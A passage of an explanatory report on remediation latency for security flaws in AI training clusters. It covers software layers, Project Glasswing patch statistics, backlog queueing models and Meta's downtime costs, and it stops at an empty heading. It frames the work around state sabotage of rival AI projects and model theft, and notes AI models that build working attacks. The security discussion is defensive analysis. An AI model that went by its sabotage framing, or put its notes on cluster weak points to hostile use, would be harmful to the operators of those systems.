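# How long it takes to fix known security flaws in AI training clusters

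## What has to be fixed in a training cluster, and by whom

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to produce an AI model. The machines run ordinary software, and all software has mistakes. A mistake that would let an outsider copy the model, damage it or halt the work is a security flaw. AI systems now find security flaws quickly, including flaws in the kind of cluster that produced them. But even if a company's AI finds a flaw in the company's own cluster before a rival does, the cluster is no safer until someone writes and publishes a fix and whoever runs the cluster installs it on every machine.

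### An argument about sabotage

The question comes out of a debate about conflict between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, holds that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that each would threaten to sabotage the other's most advanced projects. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Critics doubted that the leading project would stay vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a side that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack, and he would have states harden and disperse their AI infrastructure instead of threatening each other's. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual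 sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, assume that the United States is ahead and also count hardening among its options. Neither essay proposes using the leader's own AI for the hardening, but *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* mentions, as the story its author had mostly heard, that AIs can help to harden software and infrastructure. These ideas together suggest that the leader, meaning the developer with the most capable AI, could answer the sabotage threat by using that AI to find and fix the flaws in its own systems before a trailing attacker with weaker AI looks for them.

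That reply works only if flaws are fixed as fast as they are found. Hendrycks and Khoja write that protecting a frontier project against all its weak points would take significant time and effort and "trade off heavily with competitiveness". They give no figures, and their weak points range from lax security at the laboratories to data centres too big to bury, so their judgement is about defence in general and is weak evidence about software. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), advances in AI are likely to favour attackers in the near term, partly because they shorten the stages of an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more reassuring about sabotage, which it argues may only delay a project, since the developer can go back to the last good version of its model. That does not help against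 theft, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

Too much security would also undermine deterrence through mutual sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the narrow range of security this deterrence requires, strong enough to keep models away from non-state actors but weak enough that states can still see and sabotage each other's work. How quickly a developer fixes its security flaws would help determine whether its project falls within that range.

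### Nine layers

The cluster consists of thousands of servers, each with several GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training. At each step, every server does its share of a calculation, exchanges results with the others over a fast network, and waits for all of them to finish before the next step begins. This goes on for weeks or months. If one machine drops out, the whole job usually stops, and the operators restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. They mostly can't restart servers a few at a time while the job runs, as a company can with a website without its customers noticing, and each stop leaves every GPU in the job idle.

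The table lists the layers of software on and around those servers. Firmware is software stored inside a piece of hardware, and a container is a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The last column gives the usual case, but particular versions sometimes require more, as listed in their release notes.

| Layer | What it does | Who can write a fix | What installing the fix usually takes |
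|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Core of the operating system; controls memory, files and permissions | Kernel developers, with the Linux distributor packaging the result; the source is public, so the operator can too | Reboot, though live patching covers some fixes without one |
| GPU driver | Lets the operating system use the GPUs | The chip maker, such as NVIDIA; the source of the part inside the kernel is public | A stop for every program using the GPUs, often a reboot |
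| CUDA libraries | NVIDIA's routines for calculating on GPUs | NVIDIA | Process restart, often with a rebuilt container |
| Container toolkit | Gives containers access to the GPUs | NVIDIA; the source is public | No reboot; containers started afterwards get the fix |
| Job scheduler | Decides which job runs on which servers | The maintainers of Kubernetes or Slurm; the source is public | Restart of the scheduler's own processes; jobs mostly carry on |
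| Package mirror | Holds local copies of outside software for machines with no internet access | The mirror's vendor | Restart of the mirror |
| Network card and switch firmware | Moves data between servers | The hardware maker | Reset of the card, or a reboot or power cycle; a switch restart cuts off the servers behind it |
| Server management controller | A small separate computer through which staff control a server remotely | The server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro | Restart of the controller; the server usually keeps running |
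| The developer's own code | The training program and the tools around it | The developer | Process restart from a checkpoint |

Of the three kinds of interruption, a process restart ends one program and starts it again, a reboot reloads the whole operating system, and a power cycle cuts the electricity so that the hardware loads its firmware afresh. In a lockstep job, any of them on a server in use interrupts the whole job, so the kind of interruption matters less than whether the fix affects the running job at all. Fixes to the kernel, the driver, the CUDA libraries, the network firmware and the developer's own code usually do, while fixes to the scheduler, the mirror, the container toolkit and the management controller usually don't.

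A leading developer with a strong AI could write its own fixes for any software whose source is public, including the kernel and much of the rest. It would then be running a version that nobody else runs, and would have to carry its change into every later release until the maintainers adopted it. Firmware is harder to fix this way because hardware makers commonly sign it, and a device that checks signatures rejects anything its maker did not sign. For a flaw in such a device, the developer can only report what its AI found and wait for the maker to release a fix.

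Who installs the fix depends on who runs the machines. Many AI companies rent GPUs from specialist cloud companies called neoclouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that frontier laboratories take bare-metal clusters (whole physical servers rather than virtual machines) and generally give the neocloud no more than read-only access to their systems. On such a cluster, the laboratory would have to install most of the fixes in the table itself. A customer on a managed service shares the work with the cloud company.

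The managed version appears step by step in Google Cloud's *Perform host maintenance for nodes running training and inference workloads*. For many virtual machines a cloud company can move the running machine to another physical server while it updates the first. Google Cloud does not do this for machines with GPUs. Its instructions for a training job therefore begin with a full stop:

1. The customer stops the job, or makes sure that it has a recent checkpoint.
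2. The customer triggers maintenance of the underlying physical machines on all servers at once.
3. When that has finished everywhere, the customer upgrades the software version of the servers.
4. The job restarts.

The second and third steps could be done separately, but Google Cloud advises customers to do both in one stop. The procedure takes several hours, most of them spent on the physical machines.

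Servers that answer users' requests are updated in batches. To find how many batches fit, the operator divides the hours available by four and rounds down. With 2,000 servers and 72 hours, that makes 18 batches of at least 112 servers each. Neither procedure takes long. If a fix takes weeks to reach every machine in a training cluster, installation time can't be the main reason. More likely, the operator was waiting for a good moment to stop training.

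### Remediation latency

Remediation latency is the time from when a cluster's operator learns of a flaw until no machine in the cluster is exposed to it. It has five steps. Someone confirms that the flaw is real, writes a fix and releases it; after that the operator tests the released fix and rolls it out. Confirming, writing and releasing make up the vendor stage, because the software's maker does them. Testing and rolling out make up the operator stage. When the steps follow one another without overlap, the latency is their sum:

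latency = (confirm + write + release) + (test + roll out)

One company does all five steps for the developer's own code, but two companies divide them for the driver. The following invented case, with illustrative day counts, shows how the time is spent when fixing a driver flaw.

On day 0 a developer's AI reports that a program with ordinary rights on a GPU server could use a flaw in the driver to take control of that server. The developer tells the driver's maker, whose engineers reproduce the problem by day 4 and have a working fix by day 13. Release takes until day 30 because the maker has to build the fix into each driver version it still supports, check all of them, and publish a notice with a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed flaw. Assigning and publishing a CVE takes at least a week, according to Nanos and colleagues.

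In the operator stage, the developer first installs the new driver on a few servers and runs a shortened training job to check for slower communication or wrong numbers, because a faulty driver could ruin months of work even without an attack. This testing ends on day 38. The developer then installs the driver on most of the cluster during a planned mid-month stop in the current training run. Some servers that were away for repair come back with the old driver, and the last of them is updated on day 58. The vendor stage took 30 days and the operator stage took 28.

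Suppose AI can also help with the repair, and confirming the flaw and writing the fix take 2 days instead of 13. The total falls from 58 days to 47, or by about a fifth. That gain is much smaller than the gain in finding the flaw, which may have taken the AI an afternoon. The remaining days go to compatibility checks, trial runs and waiting for a stop in training. AI can shorten some of this, for instance by writing better tests, but a trial run meant to show that training stays stable for several days still takes several days.

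Finding more flaws does not lengthen the rollout in proportion, because the operator can apply fifty fixes during one stop as easily as a single fix. It doesn't make the stop happen sooner either, unless the operator decides that what the AI found is serious enough to interrupt the run.

Comparisons between clusters also depend on when latency is counted from. If two clusters both have the driver flaw fixed on day 58, an operator who first heard of it from the public notice on day 30 has a latency of 28 days, while the developer whose AI found it has a latency of 58 days. Both clusters were exposed for the same time, and the developer looks slower only because it knew sooner.

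### Patches, mitigations and who knows

The driver update in the example is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. A mitigation blocks use of the flaw without removing it, most commonly by switching off the affected feature. Mitigations can be very quick because the operator often needs nothing from the vendor. Once a mitigation works on every machine, none is exposed and the latency ends, perhaps on day 1 instead of day 58. But the flaw is still in the software, so a server that comes back from repair with the feature switched on is exposed again. Some features cannot be switched off, such as the GPU driver in a cluster that exists to use GPUs. The developer in the example could allow only the training job to run on those servers. Fewer people could then reach the flaw, but anyone who got in through the job itself could still reach it.

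A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix existed when someone first found or used it. A known flaw is one that somebody has publicly disclosed, whether or not a given machine has the patch. The driver flaw starts as a zero-day that only the developer and the maker are certain to know about, and it becomes a known flaw on day 30. The next 28 days may well be more dangerous for this cluster than the days before, because anyone can read the notice about the update and learn where to look for the flaw.

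Vendors try to reduce the effect with an embargo, a period in which only selected parties know of the flaw so that they can prepare. NVIDIA runs such a programme, and Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join it. If the developer in the example had received the finished driver under embargo on day 22, its eight days of testing would have ended on the day of the notice, and the public phase would have lasted 20 days instead of 28. An embargo relies on outsiders not finding the same flaw in the meantime. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads work on its kernel, thinks this is unlikely for flaws that AI finds. In remarks that Nanos and colleagues quote, he calls such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret", because what one person's model can find, other people's models have probably found too.

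## Project Glasswing: thousands of flaws found, and how many were fixed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in large programs and build working attacks with little human help. Members were to search their own software and open-source software for flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations without naming them. NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation were launch partners, so the programme reached some of the software that training clusters run.

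The flaws the model found still had to go through the vendor stage. Anthropic has published enough figures to follow that stage for open-source code, but far fewer for its partners' own code.

### Partners' code and open-source code

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the company's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gives no total for the flaws that partners had fixed. It also withholds details of the flaws, because the industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

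Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. According to a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard from 22 May, posted to a mailing list hosted by the open-source security project Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, and as far as it knew they had patched 97. Of the 530 reported flaws that were high or critical, maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 serious flaws that had passed the checks.

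The 97 patches went to open-source projects, while the 10,000 flaws are in the partners' own products, so dividing one number by the other gives a meaningless figure. Some summaries make this mistake, including one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which describes the 1,596 open-source flaws as part of the 10,000 and arrives at a repair rate below 1%. Maintainers had patched about 6% of all the reported open-source flaws and 14% of the serious ones.

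That leaves 22 patches for the 1,066 less serious flaws, or 2%. Maintainers may have dealt with the more serious flaws first. However, Anthropic also sent 1,129 of its reports without the outside check, usually because maintainers asked for that, and 954 of them concerned less serious flaws. Maintainers have to work out whether an unchecked report is true before they start on a fix.

### From May to November

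A count taken in May is weak evidence about repair times, because Anthropic was still early in the 90-day window. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw has a related weakness, because it leaves out every flaw that was still open, which in May was 455 of the 530. If maintainers fix four flaws out of ten within two weeks and need half a year for the other six, an average taken in the third week will still be two weeks or less.

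Besides the early date, Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches. Some maintainers patch a flaw without publishing a notice, and Anthropic, which has to search for those patches itself, probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly by a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. If the early date had been the main reason, the share of patched flaws should have risen steeply by the autumn. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) put these figures on the dashboard, set here beside those from May:

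| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while Anthropic reported about 149. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled.

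The two dates also allow a rough test of the 90-day explanation. By 2 November maintainers had known about all 1,596 flaws in the May count for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, 967 of the 1,596, or 61%, would still have been open, and the real share is probably higher because some patches must have gone to later reports. Not all of the 967 need a fix, since some reports will be wrong, repeat a flaw already known to the maintainer, or concern code the maintainer doesn't intend to change. But the outside firms confirm 94% of the findings they check, so unless the unchecked reports are much worse, errors explain only a small part. Maintainers have responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so for most reports the delay comes after someone has read them.

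Findings also wait in a queue before they reach the maintainers. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had passed 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers, and it says many others are still waiting because of limited capacity. A shortage of people to check findings and repair code has therefore limited the programme.

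Some of the flaws are in software that training clusters use. Anthropic's list of published records includes two flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and one in runc, a program that starts containers, that put the server's own files at risk. "Patched" on the dashboard means the maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic warns that it does not mean users have widely installed the fix, so these figures don't cover whether or when operators installed it.

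The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic released no details and expected people to trust it. The complaint about patches has held up fairly well. Anthropic has since released some details, and the dashboard now names the flaws whose disclosure window has closed. It also has a ledger of 7,349 findings, each with a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, so that anyone can check the details against the code once they are published. A match proves that Anthropic had those details when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

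Schneier also rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mosk cites a benchmark used by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 40.7. But that benchmark measures how well a model builds attacks on flaws, not how well it finds them, and Anthropic concedes that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws.

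### Firms with access against firms without it

Nobody can tell from Anthropic's counts alone how many of these flaws would have been found anyway, or whether the extra work slowed other repairs. Mosk had a way to find out because Anthropic's terms allowed only some software firms to get the model. Anthropic has barred firms under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. Mosk compared 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) to 267 Chinese firms, using the public record of flaws from October 2025 to September 2026. Nearly all of these flaws have a CVE.

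His method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the change over the same months at the firms without it. The equation he estimated is, in words:

log(1 + flaws published) = firm + month + β × access

"Firm" stands for whatever is permanently different about a company, such as Microsoft's size, and "month" for whatever affected every company in a given month. "Access" is 1 for a firm in the months when it had the model and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β is 0.784. Because the left side is a logarithm, access multiplied the number of published flaws by about 2.2. A firm that published 29 flaws a month before it had access would publish about 36 more a month with it.

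The rise doesn't seem to come from trivial flaws or a backlog of old reports. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times. At the firms with access, the median time between reserving a CVE and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog would have lengthened it. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. Mosk also tested a pretend launch date one year before the real one and found no effect, as expected if the method works.

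It is less certain how much of the rise is due to Mythos. When Mosk allows for the release of Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model that came out in February 2026, the estimate for Mythos drops from 0.784 to 0.486, which still means a rise of about 63%. Some of the effect he then attributes to Opus 4.6 may be due to Mythos, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March. When he compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, the estimate is 0.339, a rise of about 40%, and is only weakly significant. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June, and the effect at the Glasswing firms was still growing in May.

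The more important finding for remediation latency is that repairs did not slow down. Mosk used 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, had reported to software makers. The programme records when it reported each flaw and publishes a notice once the maker has shipped a fix, so the time between those dates covers most of the vendor stage. Relative to other makers, those with access to Mythos were no slower than before and may have been faster. Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Security teams at Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat did not have the model, but their median time from the publication of a flaw to a packaged fix stayed at one day.

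But the Glasswing firms were already slow before they had access. They took about 109 days from report to fix (Mosk's average, converted back from its logarithm), far longer than the 30-day vendor stage in the invented driver example, and fixed only 28% of the flaws within 90 days. If they are no slower than before, they still take more than three months on average.

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms relative to the 26 others, and the total for the whole group stayed at about 6.5 a month. The share therefore fell mostly because the firms published more flaws while attackers exploited about as many as before. Mosk calls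 the fall "suggestive rather than established". His counts rule out a doubling in exploited flaws but not a moderate change in either direction, and the attackers did not have Mythos.

For a training cluster, the two most important limits of Mosk's analysis are that it covers only flaws that firms have published and doesn't show when users installed the fixes. Including unpublished flaws could change his answer about speed. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas his estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across all 13 firms. He accepts that a shortage of people to make fixes may be holding up unpublished flaws. A maker could easily be quick to fix flaws reported by outsiders, who commonly set a deadline for publication, while flaws found by its own AI wait on a private list.

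Nanos and colleagues, who test rented GPU clouds, counted CVEs by quarter in NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch (a widely used library for building AI models), Kubernetes and Docker, and found no significant change. In the Linux kernel, the count for June 2026, when discussion of AI and hacking peaked, was close to that of a typical month, but August was heading for a record.

Nanos and colleagues did find a significant rise among Glasswing members compared with other organisations, which agrees with Mosk on the one question both studies address. But they have doubts about the result, because members have a reason to publish many fixes to advertise their membership, and because running as many tests as they did will produce some significant results by chance. They also saw a surge across NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole, and they think faster-changing code and heavier use explain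 it better than AI discovery of flaws does.

According to Mosk, NVIDIA as a whole published 11.5 flaws a month before the launch and 67 a month from June to September. Nanos and colleagues looked at individual products in a study published in August and found nothing unusual in the driver or CUDA. The extra flaws may be in other NVIDIA products, or they may have been published too late for that study to include. Either way, an operator can't assume that the programme has already found and fixed the flaws in the driver its cluster depends on.

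### Why a backlog forms

When flaws arrive faster than people fix them, the unfixed ones pile up, and a newly found flaw has to wait behind them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, turns this into a small model. In each week,

new work = k × λ × U × θ

where U is the number of undiscovered flaws in the software, λ is the share of them that people would find in a week without AI, k is how many times faster AI makes the search, and θ is the share of the discoveries worth acting on. Repair has a ceiling, μ, the largest number of flaws the team can fix in a week. The backlog grows whenever the new work exceeds μ. It follows that there is a critical speed-up, k = μ / (λ × U × θ), above which a team that used to cope starts to fall behind.

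In an invented example, a program has 400 undiscovered flaws. Without AI, people find 1% of them a week, half of those need a fix, and the team can fix 5 a week. At first only 2 flaws a week need fixing, so the team has time to spare. The critical speed-up is 5 / 2, or 2.5. If AI makes the search ten times faster, roughly the increase that some Glasswing partners reported, the new work rises to 20 fixes a week and the backlog grows by 15 in the first week.

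The backlog peaks at about 81 fixes after about 14 weeks, when the search has used up enough of the supply of flaws that new work has fallen to 5 fixes a week. The team needs until week 39 to clear it. A flaw that joins the queue at its longest waits about 16 weeks, even though the team works as quickly on each fix as before.

The outcome is worse if programmers keep adding flaws. With 12 new flaws a week and a search that finds them all, the team has 6 fixes to make each week but can make only 5, so it never catches up. Faghani's only condition for a stable backlog over the long run is that average new work stays below average repair capacity.

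The model applies to each project separately, which makes the Glasswing figures harder to interpret. The 4,458 open reports in November average fewer than seven for each of the 680 projects, and a paid team could probably handle seven. But many maintainers are volunteers, and the reports are surely not spread evenly. A handful of reports could exceed the ceiling for some projects, while others have no backlog.

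Faghani adds a second mechanism, in which an overloaded team also gets worse at choosing what to fix first, so dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. He simulates networks of 260 connected systems to see how far an attacker would get. On a network with a few heavily connected hubs, doubling repair capacity cut the measure of damage to 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. These results seem to conflict with the paper's abstract, which singles out weaker links as the better remedy on such networks. Faghani did not fit the simulation to data from any real organisation and presents its results as qualitative only, but the arithmetic of the queue doesn't depend on them.

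### Whether AI can write the fixes too

AI could also help with the shortage of repair, and Sistany (2026) accepts in *After Cheap Discovery* that it has become good at writing patches. In tests on C and C++ code, recent research systems produce a plausible patch for more than 80% of the flaws. A plausible patch stops the known demonstration of the flaw and passes the program's existing tests. However, somebody had already located and understood the flaws used to evaluate these systems, so they were the easiest to repair.

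Sistany argues that writing the patch rarely took the most work. Someone also has to work out what else the change affects, check that it breaks nothing, and backport it, or adapt it to each older version the maker still supports. Then the maker has to schedule a release, and customers have to upgrade. When a patch is hard to write, it is usually because the flaw lies in how the parts of a system fit together, which is where automated repair is weakest. If AI fixes the simple flaws first, these hard ones will make up a growing share of those left, and he thinks they tend to be the ones attackers value.

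Sistany's evidence comes from the operator stage. Verizon's yearly report on security breaches uses a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2025 organisations had fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of flaws left untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Qualys, a security company that worked on the report, found that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days while the workload grew by 78%. He interprets this to mean that teams fixed the flaws they got to as fast as before, but got to a smaller share of the total.

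These figures show organisations falling behind, but they are poor evidence about AI-written patches. They cover 2025, before Glasswing, and concern operators installing fixes rather than software makers producing them. Sistany acknowledges that they establish a mechanism but don't measure the release decisions he is writing about. He also says his stronger claim, that better patch writing cannot keep up with better discovery, is "argued rather than measured". He knows of no published breakdown of what a fix costs, and the claim fails if writing the patch turns out to be most of that cost.

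How much depends on that breakdown is easy to see in the example of the program with 400 flaws. Suppose AI takes over the writing of patches completely and for free, and people still do everything else at the old speed:

| Share of the work on a fix that goes into writing the patch | Fixes per week once AI writes the patches | Longest backlog | Wait at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes no patches | 5 | 81 | 16 weeks |
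| One fifth | 6.25 | 65 | 10 weeks |
| Half | 10 | 31 | 3 weeks |
| Four fifths | 25 | None | None |

Even perfect AI repair leaves a wait of more than two months if writing the patch is a fifth of the work, but it prevents a backlog from forming if writing the patch is four fifths of the work.

The evidence from Glasswing does not clearly support Sistany's view. Anthropic reports that the maintainers who asked it to slow down wanted more time to design patches, which he thinks is the easy part. Results from Claude Security, a tool Anthropic released in May that searches a company's code and proposes fixes, fit his view better. In its first three weeks, customers patched over 2,100 flaws with a model weaker than Mythos, while maintainers of open-source projects had patched 97 by then. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source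 fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. That would make coordination the slow part, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the tool had found or how hard they were to fix.

Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser, and found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release. Google's Chrome team says it has fully automated finding and fixing bugs, and Nanos and colleagues think projects now held back by human checking might speed up in the same way if they copied Google. Mozilla and Google write the code, test it and decide when to release it. They can also get browser updates to users unusually easily.

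A leading AI developer is in the same position with its own training program, so its AI could probably find and fix flaws there quickly. It still depends on the maker to fix firmware and the closed parts of NVIDIA's software, and Mosk's 109 days is the best available guide to how long large software makers take. The operator then has to install the fix, and some rented GPU clouds had not installed one for NVIDIA's container toolkit.

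## Meta's training clusters: the cost of a stop and the schedule of updates

For much of the software on a GPU server, installing a released fix means stopping the training job, and operators have reasons to delay. Meta and a few other companies have published how often their training jobs stop and how long restarts take. These figures are enough to estimate how much of the operators' reluctance is about money. Meta has also described how it updates its servers a few at a time so that most of the cluster keeps running.

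### Why one missing server stops the job

When a server drops out of a lockstep job, the others can't simply continue without it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), drawing on experience at Meta, explains that the usual communication software needs a complete list of the GPUs when the job starts and can't change it later. So the operator's automation shuts the program down everywhere, swaps in a replacement server and restarts from the last checkpoint.

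Restarting a job on about 98,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, even after much work to shorten it. Finding a replacement server can take five minutes if the job hands back all its GPUs and asks for a new set, so Meta keeps a few servers on standby. Reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds on a 16,000-GPU job and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart lasts several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the program has to set up data loading again.

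Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. In the loss, they count the restart, the work since the last checkpoint that the job has to repeat, and the time spent saving checkpoints, which is lost even when nothing fails. Before a planned stop, the operator can save a checkpoint and avoid nearly all of the repeated work. The loss from a planned security update is therefore the length of the update plus one restart.

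### How often training jobs stop anyway

The most detailed public record of a large run is still the one for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 GPUs and released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the training, during which the job stopped 466 times, or nearly nine times a day. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The other 47, about one stop in ten, were planned, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or because an operator changed the configuration or the dataset, so not all of them were for updates. The paper also reports at least one interruption a day from maintenance, which is slightly more than 47 in 54 days. That figure may include unplanned maintenance on single servers, which the paper's breakdown counts among the unexpected stops.

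Meta nevertheless spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If that figure holds for the same 54 days, the job lost less than 130 hours to 466 stops, an average of under 17 minutes each. At that average, the 47 planned stops would have taken about 13 hours, or 1% of the period. Meta's upgrades during the run included new versions of the Linux kernel, and staff had to intervene manually only three times. So it was possible in 2024 to update one of the deepest layers of a cluster during a large run.

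Later runs of moderate size have had a higher share of useful time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues found 95% to 97% on a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total at eight GPUs per server. Maintenance caused 42 of the 678 interruptions they list (6.2%), software bugs caused 48, and kernel faults caused 39, though some of the kernel faults may have started in the hardware. A firmware bug in some storage drives caused a growing number of failures by switching the drives to read-only. An operator who avoids updating software to protect a run therefore also loses time to bugs in the old version.

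The results are much worse at 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Each restart takes 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 minutes (44%) for training. To reduce this loss, they divide the GPUs into 10 to 20 replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each train a full copy of the model on different data and regularly combine what they have learned. When a GPU fails, only its own replica restarts, copying the current state of the model from a healthy replica while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3.

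| Job | GPUs | Interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,000 | 466 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | Not given for the job | Up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | 32,000 | About 9 a day | 95–97% |
| Meta, whole job restarts | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, one replica restarts | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

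The 44% depends heavily on the failure rate. If each server in a 100,000-GPU cluster failed only as often as each server in the 32,000-GPU job did, the cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and restarting the whole job each time would still leave 80% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues take the higher rate from Meta's production data but don't explain why it is higher.

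Smaller operators take longer to recover. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs on which several companies trained a language model in late 2025. There, 23 training runs ended abnormally and lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each, because the operators saved a checkpoint only about every 2.2 hours for most of the period. Reloading the checkpoint and the data took another 33 minutes on average. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when the system restarted the job by itself (only 4 cases) and 3.3 hours when people did it (only 17 cases). The longest manual recovery took 53 hours. Jobs that failed at night or on weekends often stayed down until somebody responded.

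Checkpoints could have limited some of that loss. Lablup uses a standard formula, in which *c* is the time to save a checkpoint, *I* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the average time between failures:

share of time lost = c / I + I / (2M)

Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest at I = √(2cM). On this cluster a save took about 18 seconds and failures were about 56 hours apart, so the best interval was about 45 minutes. That would have lost about 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the interval the operators used. Neither figure includes the time to restart.

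### What a six-hour stop costs

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days and stops all of them for six hours to install an update. This example assumes a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, but actual prices depend on the chip and the length of the contract. Halving the price would halve the dollar figures and leave the percentages unchanged.

| | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | Share of the run |
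|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 216 million | $648 million | 100% |
| One six-hour stop | 600,000 | $1.8 million | 0.3% |
| One such stop every week | 7.7 million | $23 million | 3.6% |

Six hours is probably more than a single update needs. In *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied upgrades across Meta's data centres and found that a firmware upgrade typically takes one to two hours. An operating system upgrade takes about as long, and a kernel upgrade often takes less than half an hour.

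One six-hour stop in 90 days would add little to the time a cluster of this size already loses to failures. By Salpekar and colleagues' figures, a job on 100,000 GPUs loses more than 13 hours a day to failures if it restarts as a whole, and nearly five if it uses separate replicas. Weekly stops are much harder to accept, because they would about double the 3% to 5% that Meta loses to failures on 32,000 GPUs, and a company would be paying $23 million for updates that are mostly routine.

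### The risk of a bad update

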